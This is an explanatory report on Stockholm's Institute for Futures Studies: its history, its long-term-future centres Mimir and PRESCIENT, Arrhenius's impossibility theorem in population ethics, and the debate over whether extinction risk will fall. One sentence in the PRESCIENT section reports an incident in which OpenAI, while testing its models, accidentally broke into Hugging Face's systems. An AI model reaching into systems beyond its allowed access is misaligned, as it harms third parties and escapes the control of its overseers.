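# The Institute for Futures Studies in Stockholm and its research on existential risk and the long-term future

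## What is the Institute for Futures Studies, and how did it come to study existential risk?

The Institute for Futures Studies (Institutet för framtidsstudier, IFFS) is an independent research foundation in Stockholm. Just over a hundred people work there, including sociologists, philosophers, political scientists, criminologists and demographers. Most study present-day issues, such as the integration of young immigrants, organised crime or the use of AI in public agencies. A smaller group, mostly philosophers, studies the very long-term future: what people alive now owe to those who may live centuries from now, how likely humanity is to last that long, and how advanced artificial intelligence might affect that likelihood.

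An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential, such as a collapse of civilisation from which humanity never recovers. Extinction risk covers only the outcomes in which no humans survive. Longtermism is the view that effects on the far future are a major reason, or the main one, for choosing one action over another today. A person can want to prevent extinction without being a longtermist, since the deaths of everyone now alive would be reason enough.

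### From government office to foundation

In 1971 the Swedish government set up a commission under Alva Myrdal, a cabinet minister, to decide what form research on the future should take. Interest in such research had grown out of social upheaval and a growing fear of environmental damage and over-population, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *History of the Institute*. The commission delivered its report, *Choosing One's Future*, in 1972, and the government opened a Secretariat for Futures Studies in 1973. Haikola's doctoral thesis in history, *Framtidens fragmentering* (2023), covers the secretariat's first decade. The secretariat began inside the Prime Minister's Office, where the Social Democratic government wanted it both to inform policy and to stir public debate, and about ten years later it moved to a state research council. In 1987 it became the present foundation,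 the Institute for Futures Studies.

The government still appoints the nine members of the board, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *About us* page, and the board appoints the director, who runs both the organisation and its science. The director leads mainly through a research programme, written for four to six years at a time. Researchers work within that programme, mostly on grants that they or the institute have won from research councils and other funders, while a government subsidy provides base funding. The number of researchers can therefore vary considerably from one programme to the next, and the arrangement gives the director's interests unusual weight.

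The institute's director since 2014 has been Gustaf Arrhenius, a professor of practical philosophy known for his work in population ethics, the study of how to compare futures that contain different numbers of people. His first research programme, *Which Future?* (Arrhenius 2016), covered 2015–2020. His second, *Mänsklighetens vägval* ("Humanity's path forward"), is the institute's ninth and runs from 2021 to 2026. Its four themes are future generations, democracy, the social effects of new technology, and what he calls the socially sustainable society.

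The institute has grown quickly under him. Its research programme had 31 people in 2015, 45 in 2016 and 57 in 2017, according to its annual report, *Årsredovisning 2017*. The institute's *Verksamhetsrapport 2024* (2025) lists 108 employees, 74 projects and about 130 scientific articles and book chapters for 2024. It puts research activity that year at 74 million Swedish kronor, up from 62 million the year before.

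Little of that growth has to do with existential risk or the long-term future, which are a minority interest at the institute. The European Research Council gave the sociologist Jan O. Jonsson 40 million kronor for a study that will follow young people in a hundred Swedish schools over 15 years. In 2025 the environmental research foundation Mistra awarded another 40 million to Mistra Clean, a programme at IFFS on how corruption and environmental crime weaken Sweden's environmental governance (Mistra, *Årsredovisning 2025*, 2026).

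### Climate ethics as the way in

The institute's largest project on future people was Climate Ethics and Future Generations, which ran from 2018 to 2023 with money from Riksbankens Jubileumsfond, a Swedish foundation for research in the humanities and social sciences. Arrhenius led it, with the philosopher Krister Bykvist and the political scientist Göran Duus-Otterström as deputies. The institute's activity report for the project's final year, *Verksamhetsrapport 2023*, lists more than thirty members, including the philosophers John Broome and Hilary Greaves and the economist Partha Dasgupta.

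Part of the work concerned how to divide costs fairly. One question was whether the polluter, if polluters should pay, is a country, a company, or the person who buys the goods. Another was whether past emissions should count against people who merely inherited the roads and factories those emissions helped build. But Arrhenius gives most weight to the problem that climate policy affects how many people will live and which ones, because different policies lead different parents to have different children at different times. Ordinary theories of justice were not designed for this, since they deal with how to share things within a given group of people.

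If a person owes their existence to the policies that damaged the climate, it is hard to say that those policies wronged them, and they might even waive a right to an undamaged environment. Fully ranking two climate policies also requires a way to compare a larger population with a smaller one. The classical theories give either no guidance on this or guidance that looks absurd, which Arrhenius describes as a major problem for the UN's climate panel, the IPCC. Extinction is the extreme case, since it means comparing some future population with none at all.

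In a smaller part of the programme, Malcolm Fairbrother, Arrhenius, Bykvist and Tim Campbell surveyed people in Sweden, Spain, South Korea and China about policies that would limit climate change or reduce the national debt. People generally wanted to do well by future generations and said they were willing to pay for it, and their answers were correlated with how much they trusted their society's institutions. Survey respondents don't have to pay what they say they would, and the finding about trust may matter more, because people who doubt that a government will spend the money well have a reason to refuse, however much they care about their descendants.

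Existential risk as a subject in its own right entered by another door. In the 2021–2026 programme it stands under new technologies, after the pages on AI and biotechnology, and the argument for studying it starts there. Diseases that are both highly contagious and highly lethal are rare in nature, but a laboratory could make one. Advances in AI and biology could thus yield weapons capable of ending the species or of causing a permanent collapse. Arrhenius then sets out questions that belong mostly to decision theory:

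- How should decision-makers choose when they know that their choice may have outcomes nobody has thought of? His example is geoengineering, the deliberate cooling of the planet.
- Is the precautionary principle a rule for choosing between options, or a rule about how to frame the decision in the first place?
- Do catastrophic risks differ in kind from risks that are merely bad, so that a rational person facing catastrophe may break principles that hold in ordinary cases?

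He also raises the problem of estimating the probability of an event as rare as a global catastrophe, and asks whether the present generation faces choices of decisive importance for the future, as some writers believe. These are philosophical questions, and the institute's work on existential risk is best judged as theory about how to think and choose. The programme includes no plans to build early-warning systems or test vaccines.

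Several small projects addressed the same concerns. Greaves, an Oxford philosopher, led one on longtermism, about whether and how decisions can take account of consequences long after the decision-maker's death. Another was about how many people the earth can support at a given level of welfare. According to the Institute for Futures Studies, one of that project's most surprising and worrying conclusions is that the world population could be in exponential decline as early as 2060. Karim Jebari, a philosopher at the institute, led a project on spent nuclear fuel, commissioned by the Swedish Radiation Safety Authority, on how to design and pay for institutions that will pass on knowledge about a waste store from one generation to the next.

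| Project | Years | Grant or budget (SEK) | Source of money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Climate Ethics and Future Generations | 2018–2023 | 40,930,000 | Riksbankens Jubileumsfond |
| Mimir Center | 2023–2025 | 11,200,000 | Through Effective Giving |
| Sustainable population | 2021–2023 | 6,500,000 | Global Challenges Foundation |
| Longtermism | 2022–2023 | 2,110,000 | National Philanthropic Trust |
| Final storage of nuclear waste | 2023–2024 | 540,000 | Swedish Radiation Safety Authority |

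### The Mimir Center

The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research gathered much of this under one name. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The Mimir Center for Long Term Futures Research* page describes its mission as basic academic research on the long-term future of civilisation and lists six themes:

- the long-term management of outer space
- the climate crisis, planetary boundaries and systemic vulnerabilities
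- stagnation, social collapse and enduring disorder
- relations between humans and animals
- decisions and strategic planning under great uncertainty
- personal identity and emulated minds, meaning minds that run as detailed computer simulations of a brain

The nine members have varied backgrounds. Six are philosophers or trained as philosophers: Andrea Asker, Campbell, Jebari, Julia Mosquera, Joe Roussos and Arrhenius. H. Orri Stefánsson specialises in decision theory, while Emma Engström comes from environmental modelling and Anders Sandberg from computer science.

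The money came through Effective Giving, an organisation that advises wealthy donors on where to give. In its Swedish reports, the institute describes the grant as "mediated" by Effective Giving and does not name the donor. The grant of 11.2 million kronor over three years averages about 3.7 million a year, or roughly five per cent of the institute's research activity in 2024.

Jebari led the center at first. The activity reports for 2023 and 2024 both name him, but the project page now lists Roussos as principal investigator and Jebari as "previous", so the change probably came in 2025 or later. The institute gives no reason for it. In his director's letter for 2024, Arrhenius wrote that Mimir had produced findings on how a global system of governance could radically reduce existential risk, but he cited no study.

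It is unclear whether the center continued into 2026. The project page gives its duration as 2023–2025. In November 2026 the Institute for Futures Studies' *Research projects* page still listed Mimir as active, but with the same end date and alongside other projects that had also expired. The center was also still on the institute's page for prospective donors, Institute for Futures Studies' *We are working towards a better future*, in July. On the Institute for Futures Studies' *Karim Jebari* page, Jebari writes that he "recently led" the center, which "explored" long-term questions, but also that he is currently developing an educational board game for policymakers "within the framework of Mimir". Most likely, the grant period ended on schedule and some remaining work continued, as there is no public record of a new grant.

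The researchers kept working on related subjects. Jebari now writes about AI, including the hidden assumptions in debates about superintelligence, in a project led by the political scientist Eva Erman.

### The closure in Oxford and Anders Sandberg's move

Sandberg previously worked at the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford University, where existential risk first became an academic field. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005, and its small group of philosophers, mathematicians and scientists studied catastrophic risks, AI safety and the long-term prospects of civilisation. Many of the ideas that IFFS researchers now defend or criticise were developed there. FHI closed on 16 April 2024.

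In its closing statement, FHI blamed its closure on growing administrative difficulties with the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty stopped it from raising funds and hiring in 2020, and in late 2023 decided not to renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Sandberg, who wrote FHI's final report, described a poor fit between a fast-moving institute and the slow procedures around it, and conceded that FHI had put too little effort into university politics. Oxford told the press that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, that it had decided to close the institute after such a review, and that FHI had made an important contribution to an emerging field. The two accounts are compatible, but neither explains why the faculty imposed the freeze.

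Sandberg had been a senior research fellow at FHI. He took his doctorate in computer science at Stockholm University in 2003 with a thesis on neural network models of memory, and has since worked on brain emulation, human enhancement, global catastrophic risks and how risk models mislead their users. The institute's report for 2023 lists him as a member of Mimir, so he was involved with IFFS before FHI closed. The institute's *Anders Sandberg* page describes the Oxford fellowship in the past tense but does not say when his main post changed. The change most likely came in spring 2024, when FHI closed. He still has a tie to Oxford through its Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics.

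The two institutes differ in how securely they can sustain such research. FHI had money and a reputation, but it sat inside a faculty that could stop it from using either. IFFS has its own board, so no dean can close it, and its director is himself a researcher in the field. Its research is still vulnerable because its grants are short-term and a future director might write a programme about something else.

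### PRESCIENT

The institute's newer centre, PRESCIENT (the Centre for Prediction, Research and Evaluation of Societal Consequences in Emerging New Technologies), focuses mainly on technology, especially AI. Arrhenius and the analytical sociologist Pontus Strimling lead it. The Institute for Futures Studies' *PRESCIENT* page lists sixteen other researchers, five of whom (Engström, Jebari, Roussos, Sandberg and Stefánsson) also belonged to Mimir. PRESCIENT therefore looks like a partial successor to Mimir, though the institute does not present it as one and its horizon is decades rather than millennia.

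The plan has four parts. Modellers will forecast how new technologies affect jobs, the economy, inequality and social cohesion, and will state how uncertain each forecast is. Philosophers and political theorists will assess which possible outcomes are desirable and how to decide when the probabilities are unknown. A third group will turn the findings into scenarios and advice for decision-makers in Sweden, the EU and beyond. The fourth part, unusual for an institute of this kind, is a laboratory where engineers will build open-source models, simulation tools and policy toolkits for outside partners to try.

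Almost all of this is still planned. PRESCIENT has leaders, a list of researchers and a design, but the institute has not named a funder or a budget for it, and the page points to no completed forecast or tool. The centre was missing from the institute's list of research projects in November 2026, and no headline in the Institute for Futures Studies' *News* (2026) from May to November mentioned it. The partnerships are also still intentions. The centre's connections in AI "will include" Swedish universities and partners such as DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Recorded Future, which sells intelligence on security threats, but that wording does not amount to a signed agreement.

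The institute has planned safeguards against industry influence on the centre. Long-term grants are to pay for most of the centre's operations, a public-interest charter is to put benefit to society above commercial return, and any joint project with a company is to carry "strict neutrality clauses". These rules are sensible, but they would still allow a large minority of the budget to come from industry. The institute also has not published the terms of the clauses. A guaranteed right to publish without a partner's consent would protect the centre's independence much better than a general promise of neutrality.

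Companies can also influence research by means other than money. Someone who studies frontier AI needs access to models, data and staff that only a few firms can give, and a firm can withdraw that access without breaking any contract. Researchers who know this may choose less critical questions without being asked to. The centre also intends to measure its success partly by how many people adopt its tools, which gives it another reason to stay on good terms with likely users. But access has a real benefit, because outsiders who never see the systems up close tend to make worse forecasts about them.

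The institute has so far been willing to criticise AI companies. In October 2026 it published a piece headlined "Hold Companies Accountable", after OpenAI accidentally broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, while testing its models. But OpenAI is not one of PRESCIENT's named partners, so criticising it tests the institute's independence less than criticising DeepMind would.

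## Why does population ethics matter to extinction, and what did Arrhenius prove?

A catastrophe that killed everyone would kill billions of people, but billions will also die if humanity survives, many of them painfully and too early. Most of us still think extinction would be worse. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, suggests that the key difference is whether other people live on after those who die, and asks why that should matter. One answer is that extinction would also prevent everyone who could have lived later from existing. Whether their absence counts as a loss is a question for population axiology, the theory of which populations are better or worse when they may differ in both size and welfare.

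Suppose 100 billion people have lived so far at an average welfare of 40, and another trillion will live at an average of 50 if humanity survives. A welfare of zero means a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it, and negative numbers mean worse lives.

On the total view, the value of a population is the sum of everyone's welfare. Extinction now would therefore eliminate 50 trillion units of welfare, and the loss would be ten times as large if there would otherwise have been ten times as many future people.

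On the average view, only average welfare matters. Survival would raise the average over all lives from 40 to about 49. Having ten trillion future people instead of one trillion would raise it only slightly more, to just under 50. If future people's welfare were also 40, extinction would make no difference on this view. Broome (1992) concluded in *Counting the Cost of Global Warming* that a slight chance of extinction may well be the dominant consideration for climate policy on the total view, but may be negligible on the average view.

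On a person-affecting view, an outcome is worse only if it is worse for someone. Extinction is bad for the people it kills, but the trillion who never exist as a result add nothing to its badness, because they aren't there to be worse off. Many people who find this view attractive also accept the Asymmetry, on which adding miserable lives makes the world worse but adding happy lives doesn't make it better. Since some future lives will be miserable, the Asymmetry may seem to make extinction desirable. Mogensen argues in another paper, *Do not go gentle*, that this inference rests on a misunderstanding of the sense in which happy lives are neutral.

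*Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?* (Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears, 2020) contains a short argument against the view that adding happy lives makes the world neither better nor worse. Suppose a population could grow by a group with barely good lives, or by an equally large group with excellent lives. If each addition would leave the world exactly as good as before, the two enlarged populations must be equally good. But surely it is better to add the excellent lives. A defender of neutrality can reply that the enlarged populations are not comparable in value with the original one, though Arrhenius and colleagues don't think this reply is enough. Even if they are right, the argument doesn't establish how much value a happy life adds, and the badness of extinction depends on that amount.

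### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total view gives extinction the most weight, but it also implies that for any population of people with very good lives, a large enough population of people with lives barely worth living would be better. The philosopher Derek Parfit named this the Repugnant Conclusion. His example of a life barely worth living was one of potatoes and Muzak.

This conclusion can be reached without assuming the total view. Let A be 10 billion people, each at welfare 100. A+ contains the same people, equally well off, plus another 10 billion at welfare 20. The added people have lives worth living and nobody is worse off, so A+ seems at least as good as A. B is 20 billion people, each at welfare 65. B has a higher total than A+ (1.3 trillion against 1.2 trillion), a higher average (65 against 60) and no inequality, so it seems better than A+. It follows that B is better than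 A.

The argument then repeats these steps with B in place of A. Each round adds as many people as already exist, at a fifth of their welfare, and then equalises everyone's welfare at 65 per cent of what the existing people had before. This doubles the population and raises total welfare by 30 per cent.

| Rounds | Population | Welfare of each person |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 billion | 100 |
| 1 | 20 billion | 65 |
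| 2 | 40 billion | 42 |
| 5 | 320 billion | 12 |
| 10 | 10.2 trillion | 1.3 |

Anyone who dislikes the last row has to reject a step. A defender of the average view rejects the move from A to A+, because the average drops from 100 to 60. But the average view has a worse implication if the population of A must grow. Adding 10 billion people at welfare 20 lowers the average to 60, while adding 1 billion people at −100 lowers it only to about 82, so on the average view it is better to add the billion people in torment. Arrhenius uses the name Sadistic Conclusion for the claim that it can be better to add people with negative welfare than people with positive welfare.

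Compromises between the two views have the same problem. On critical-level theories, for example, a new life improves the world only if its welfare exceeds some positive threshold. If the threshold is 10, a life at 5 counts as a loss of 5, so adding enough such lives is worse than adding a few people in agony.

### The 2011 theorem

By 2011 several philosophers had accepted the Repugnant Conclusion, and Arrhenius wanted a proof that would trouble them too. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, Arrhenius (2011) therefore starts from the Very Repugnant Conclusion, which is harder to accept. This is the claim that for any population of people with excellent lives, and any number of people in terrible suffering, a population made up of those sufferers and a great many people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than the excellent one.

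The total view also implies this. Ten billion people at 100 have a total welfare of 1 trillion, while a billion people at −100 and 1.2 trillion people at 1 have a combined total of 1.1 trillion.

A person can accept the Repugnant Conclusion and still reject this one, and Arrhenius suggests they might do so because they give suffering more weight than happiness. But a fixed multiplier wouldn't be enough, because even if suffering counted ten times as much, enough barely good lives would still outweigh it.

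The theorem has five conditions, each of which applies other things being equal. The numbers are only illustrations. Where a condition calls for "enough" people, a reader who finds the number too small may choose a larger one.

- Egalitarian Dominance: if two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then the equal one is better. A thousand people at 50 are better than a thousand people spread between 10 and 40.
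- General Non-Extreme Priority: a slight loss to one person, at any level of welfare, is acceptable if enough other people have very good lives instead of barely good ones. One person at −31 and a million at 100 are at least as good as that person at −30 and the million at 1, whoever else exists.
- Non-Elitism: a slight loss to one better-off person is acceptable if enough worse-off people rise to that person's new level. It is at least as good for 1,001 people to be at 99 as for one to be at 100 and a thousand at 10.
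- Weak Non-Sadism: there is some number of people, at some negative level, such that adding any number of people with positive welfare is at least as good as adding them. If a million people at −100 is enough misery, then adding any number of people at 1 is at least as good as adding that million.
- Weak Quality Addition: whatever population already exists, there are some excellent lives and some terrible lives such that adding the excellent ones is at least as good as adding the terrible ones plus any number of barely good ones. Ten billion people at 100 might be at least as good an addition as a billion at −100 with any number at 1.

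No theory can meet all five conditions. The proof repeats small trades until they add up to large ones. Applying Non-Elitism repeatedly justifies lowering a whole group from 100 to 2, as long as enough people rise from 1 to 2. Applying General Non-Extreme Priority repeatedly justifies lowering any number of people from 3 into torment, as long as enough others go from barely good lives to excellent ones.

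Arrhenius then combines this last result with Weak Quality Addition. The argument uses two groups of excellent lives. Adding the first is at least as good as adding some people in torment and any number of barely good lives. The second is large enough to make up for the torment. Adding both groups is therefore at least as good as adding any number of barely good lives without the torment. Arrhenius thus derives a ban on the Repugnant Conclusion without assuming it, and anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion still has to say which of the weaker conditions is false.

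The contradiction comes from five populations. Each is at least as good as the one below it.

| Population | Who is in it | Why the population above is at least as good |
|---|---|---|
| P | A vast number of people, all at 1 or 2 | |
| Q | Equally many people: a minority at 100, the rest at 1 | Non-Elitism, repeated |
| R | The minority at 100, plus a group in torment | Weak Non-Sadism |
| S | Part of the minority at 100; the other part and the tormented group at 3 | General Non-Extreme Priority, repeated |
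| T | As many people as in P, all at 3 | Weak Quality Addition, combined with the previous step |

The chain implies that P is at least as good as T. But P and T are the same size, and everyone in T is better off than everyone in P. T is therefore better than P by Egalitarian Dominance, which is a contradiction.

The philosopher Teruji Thomas noticed a small gap in the 2011 version. During the proof, Arrhenius adds more excellent lives to the existing population, and how many he adds depends on the number of people in torment. The number in torment therefore cannot depend on the existing population, so the proof needs a slightly stronger version of Weak Quality Addition than Arrhenius stated, though one that is about as hard to deny.

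### Ways out

In *The Problem of Optimal Population Size*, Arrhenius and Campbell see three responses to such theorems. One can give up a condition, become a moral sceptic, or explain away the theorems' significance. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels have instead questioned whether "at least as good as" is always transitive, as the proof requires. If it is transitive, then whenever P is at least as good as Q, and Q is at least as good as R, P is at least as good as R. Temkin and Rachels have suggested that this can fail. Arrhenius replies that he can restate the theorem without transitivity, in terms of what people ought to choose, and that it then leads to a situation in which every available choice is wrong.

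Doubts about measuring welfare do little to weaken the theorem, because it needs only a partial ranking of lives as better or worse for the people who live them. It does need some comparisons between different people's welfare, but allowing more of them doesn't avoid its conclusion, whereas allowing such comparisons is the standard way to avoid the conclusion of the economist Kenneth Arrow's theorem about social choice.

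#### Small steps

Thomas and Erik Carlson raised a more serious objection, that repeating slight losses may not lead to torment. It does so only if a finite number of them separates a very good life from a terrible one. Arrhenius had considered whether there is always another level of welfare between any two, and answered that one could then pick out a scale as fine as one likes. This doesn't meet the objection, because there could still be a gap that no finite number of small steps would cross.

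Thornley gives the most detailed reply to the objection in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, which begins with a case from the philosopher Roger Crisp. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Joseph Haydn or the life of an oyster that feels mild, constant pleasure and lives as long as the soul likes. Many people think that each extra day makes the oyster's life slightly better, but that no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

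Lexical Totalism, a theory built on this thought, gives each life one score for higher goods such as love and autonomy and another for lower goods such as pleasure. It ranks populations by their total higher goods and uses lower goods only to break ties. The theory meets all five conditions because a slight loss never includes the loss of a higher good, so the chain from excellent lives to torment breaks. Extinction is still an enormous loss if future people would have love and autonomy. But the theory also implies that the smallest gain in higher goods outweighs any amount of pleasure. Love and autonomy also seem to come in small amounts, and if they do, the chain no longer breaks. Thornley thinks this objection has some force but isn't decisive, since a good life might require several goods together, or meaning might be something a life either has or lacks.

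Thornley's own argument avoids this question by using small changes in probability, which are possible even if small changes in welfare aren't. It starts with a person whose life includes some minor harm and raises their risk of a debilitating harm by one in 10<sup>100</sup>. If a coin with that chance of heads had been flipped a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, the chance of even one head would be below one in 10<sup>73</sup>. Surely moving enough people from barely good lives to excellent ones would make up for such a small added risk. But if each tiny increase is acceptable, so is the next, and after enough of them the harm is certain. This gives Arrhenius's original condition, so the contradiction follows again.

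I think this is the strongest form of the result. A lexical theorist can refuse the tiny risk, but then no benefit to any number of already happy people could justify it, and almost everything anyone does puts someone at slightly greater risk. This version also fits real choices better, since nobody picks a future population with certainty. *Population ethics under risk*, by the institute's Arrhenius and Stefánsson (2025), also addresses how to rank uncertain prospects. Thornley's paper already cites their 2020 manuscript on the subject, which contains impossibility theorems with different conditions.

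#### Rejecting the conditions

The philosopher Simon Knutsson (2024) denies General Non-Extreme Priority. He holds that happiness for some can never make up for making a suffering person worse off, that positive welfare does not exist, and that the best population size is zero. He adds that people who find population ethics unsolved are probably more likely to make a career of it, which would make their view look more common than it is.

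The theorem can't refute Knutsson, since it shows only that the conditions conflict. He is also a counterexample to the claim in *Précis Population Ethics* (Arrhenius 2017) that everyone seems to agree on such conditions. His case is most persuasive at the end of the chain, where many people are in torment so that others can go from good lives to excellent ones, and much less persuasive for a single step, where one person is very slightly worse off and millions gain a great deal. A view on which an empty world is best also denies that extinction involves any loss of future good, which most people will find harder to accept than any of the five conditions.

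Samuel Scheffler has argued that we can work out our reasons to care about future people without ranking populations, which would let us ignore the theorems. In a seminar at the institute, *Who should care about impossibility theorems in population ethics?*, Bykvist (2023) called this a serious misunderstanding and argued that the theorems are a problem for all reasonable moral views. Arrhenius's reason is that they apply to any theory on which welfare matters at least when all else is equal. Scheffler may still be right that a person can have good reasons to prevent extinction without a theory of which populations are better. But those reasons don't settle the choice between a larger, poorer future and a smaller, richer one, and Arrhenius's version of the theorems about what people ought to choose applies directly to that choice.

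#### The joint statement

In 2021, 29 philosophers and economists stated in the journal *Utilitas* that an adequate theory need not avoid the Repugnant Conclusion (Zuber, Venkatesh and colleagues, *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*). Four of them, Stefánsson, Dean Spears, Johan Gustafsson and Tim Campbell, listed the institute as an affiliation. John Broome and Hilary Greaves, who were members of the institute's climate ethics programme, also signed, but Arrhenius and Bykvist did not.

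The signatories don't say that the Repugnant Conclusion is true, and they disagree about why it is acceptable for a theory to imply it. Some think our intuitions about very large numbers are unreliable, or that we imagine a life "barely worth living" as a bad one. Others think the concept of such a life is unclear.

The statement doesn't undermine the 2011 theorem, because avoiding the Repugnant Conclusion isn't one of its five conditions. But the doubt about large numbers also applies to Weak Quality Addition, which requires a judgement about "any number" of barely good lives. If we can't grasp how much good a trillion trillion of them contain, we should trust that judgement less too.

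### Does the dispute matter in practice?

Arrhenius and colleagues argue that climate policy may not have to wait for an answer, because rival theories can support the same policy. Their best example is investment in the education and status of girls and women in developing countries. It improves lives now. It also leads some women to have fewer children, which counts against it on the total view, but by reducing the threat from climate change it may allow more good lives later than it prevents this century. If so, both total and average wellbeing rise. They acknowledge, however, that a politician with little political capital may need to know how much worse it is to cut emissions by 95 per cent than by 100, and theories that support the same best policy can differ on that.

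They also point out that real policies never involve unlimited populations. Someone could follow the total view up to some enormous population size and leave open what happens beyond it, which avoids the Repugnant Conclusion as Parfit stated it. But they raise a good objection to their own proposal. Suppose the limit is 10<sup>58</sup> people, Nick Bostrom's estimate of how many simulated lives the universe could support, and an excellent life is worth a hundred barely good ones. Then for any excellent population of up to about 10<sup>56</sup> people, some larger population of barely good lives within the limit is still better. Such a limit helps least with extinction, since the people who worry most about it often have futures of that size in mind.

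They apply the argument about agreement to extinction. Economic growth and human development might make wars of mass destruction and pandemics less likely, and extra spending on, for example, asteroid deflection might add little by comparison. Defenders of the total and average views could then support the same policies. But this is an empirical conjecture, and growth also brings new technologies that the institute's own research programme treats as a source of catastrophic risk.

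The argument carries over to extinction only in part. Nearly everyone can agree that preventing extinction is good, since extinction would kill everyone alive, but they may disagree about how much to spend on it. Suppose a measure lowers the chance of extinction by one in a million and does nothing else. It saves 8,000 lives on average if we count only the roughly eight billion people alive now, and about a million if we also count a trillion future people. If the same money could save 100,000 lives in some other way, the choice depends on whether those future people count. It also depends on whether a trillion is the right number, which in turn depends on how long humanity is likely to last if it survives the present dangers.

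## Will extinction risk fall if humanity survives the next few centuries?

Many people who write about extinction think that humanity is passing through an unusually dangerous period and will be much safer if it comes out the other side. Karim Jebari and Julia Adler defend this view in a working paper for the Mimir Center, *The Time of Perils and a World System of Governance* (Jebari and Adler, 2025). The time of perils hypothesis, as they define it, makes two claims:

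- Extinction risk is higher now than at any earlier time in human history.
- It will fall drastically and permanently if humanity survives for a few more centuries.

Few dispute the first claim, though people disagree about when the dangerous period began. The second is harder to believe. People usually think risk is high today because new technology allows destruction on a scale that used to be impossible. Future technology will probably be even more powerful, so by the same reasoning risk would keep rising.

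The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *High Risk, Low Reward* (Thorstad, 2023) that the second claim has had little real defence. The astronomer Carl Sagan and the philosopher Toby Ord both hope that humanity will grow wiser, but neither explains in much detail why it should, or how wisdom would cut the risk so far and so fast. Settling other planets would help protect humanity from asteroids and supervolcanoes, but Ord puts all natural risks together at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a tiny part of his estimate of the total risk. A pathogen that had killed everyone on Earth could probably reach Mars too.

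Thorstad has more respect for an economic argument by Leopold Aschenbrenner. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so a rational society shifts its spending towards safety until the risk almost disappears. Thorstad's main doubts are that Aschenbrenner's model treats consumption as the source of the danger, when most of the worry is about technology, and that it assumes societies spend the right amount on safety, even though each country would rather let others pay.

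### How much depends on the second claim

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimates a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe this century. That includes a permanent collapse of civilisation, so his figure for extinction alone would be lower. Jebari and Adler nevertheless use the one-in-six figure to illustrate extinction risk. If the risk stayed at one in six per century, the chance of catastrophe within 1,000 years would be 1 − (5/6)<sup>10</sup>, or 84 per cent.

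In Thorstad's simplest model, the risk is the same in every century, and each century that humanity survives has the same value. If the risk is *r*, humanity survives (1 − *r*)/*r* centuries on average, including this one, which is 5 when *r* is one in six. Halving this century's risk adds only 0.5 centuries to that average, because it raises the chance of surviving this century from 10/12 to 11/12, and surviving it means surviving six centuries on average (this one and five more).

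The gain is also 0.5 if the risk starts at 2 per cent. There is less risk to remove but a longer future to save, and the two effects cancel out. People who think extinction is likely therefore can't simply conclude that preventing it matters more.

The result is very different if the danger is temporary. If the risk stays at one in six per century for three centuries and then drops to 1 in 10,000, humanity has a 58 per cent chance of surviving those three centuries and can then expect to last about 10,000 more. Its overall expected survival time is about 5,800 centuries, and halving this century's risk adds about 580. The table shows this gain, in centuries, under other assumptions.

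| Length of the dangerous period | Later risk 1 in 100 | Later risk 1 in 1,000 | Later risk 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 centuries | 6 | 58 | 580 |
| 10 centuries | 2 | 17 | 160 |
| 20 centuries | 0.7 | 3 | 27 |
| 50 centuries | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 |

Great efforts to survive the dangerous period make sense only if it is short and the later risk is very low. Thorstad compares someone who has a 20 per cent chance of dying on each day of a weekend with someone who faces the same odds every day for a year. The first person should do a great deal to survive until Monday, but the second will almost certainly die whatever they do and might as well enjoy the time left.

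A reply to Thorstad, *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, makes a good point about uncertainty. Someone who gives the three-century case only a 1 per cent chance, and otherwise expects constant risk, should still value the halving at about 6 centuries, nearly all of it from the case they think unlikely. At 10 per cent, the value is 58 centuries. So Jebari and Adler could make a large difference by showing that the hypothesis is more plausible, even if they can't show that it's true. A sceptic can answer that even 1 per cent is far too high for a future of a million years, or that small chances of enormous gains shouldn't decide what we do.

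### The argument from world politics

The mechanism Jebari and Adler propose is a "world system of governance", meaning global political institutions that would make war between states much less likely, settle disputes with an authority that states accept as legitimate, and make cooperation much easier. It could be a voluntary union of sovereign states or a single world state with a monopoly on force. Today's system is anarchic in the international relations sense that no authority above the states can enforce rules on them.

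Such a system would lower extinction risk in three ways. First, it would make war between great powers less likely, and probably only great powers have enough weapons to threaten the species. Even a nuclear war between India and Pakistan, with their present arsenals, would be unlikely to cause a nuclear winter that killed everyone.

It would also end the rivalry that leads great powers to build dangerous things carelessly in peacetime. The Soviet biological weapons programme could produce up to 90 tonnes of weaponised smallpox, and in 1979 it accidentally released anthrax spores. Jebari and Adler expect the same competitive pressure to make advanced AI more dangerous.

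Finally, countries could cooperate on problems that none of them will solve alone. During the COVID-19 pandemic, governments hoarded protective equipment and some spread disinformation about foreign vaccines. Less obviously, asteroid defence also calls for cooperation, because equipment that can push an asteroid away from Earth can also push one towards it. Sagan argued that building it without trusted global institutions would make extinction more likely. A world system could also free some of the money that countries spend on their armed forces, which came to 2.4 trillion dollars in 2023, though that money might not go to reducing other risks.

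This third mechanism fills a gap in Aschenbrenner's argument, although Jebari and Adler do not make the connection. Countries underspend on safety because most of the benefit goes to others, and an authority that could tax or sanction all of them would remove that incentive to underspend.

Jebari and Adler find that each of the three main schools of international relations includes scholars who expect such a system to emerge.

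Realists think states care most about security. After 1945 some of them concluded that nuclear weapons had made the old system unworkable, because even a small state could now destroy a large one. James Burnham predicted in 1947 that this would lead to either the destruction of civilisation or a world empire. Daniel Deudney, a later writer in this tradition, prefers a federal arrangement without a world state. States would accept institutions that slow the use of the most destructive weapons and require several separate authorities to approve it.

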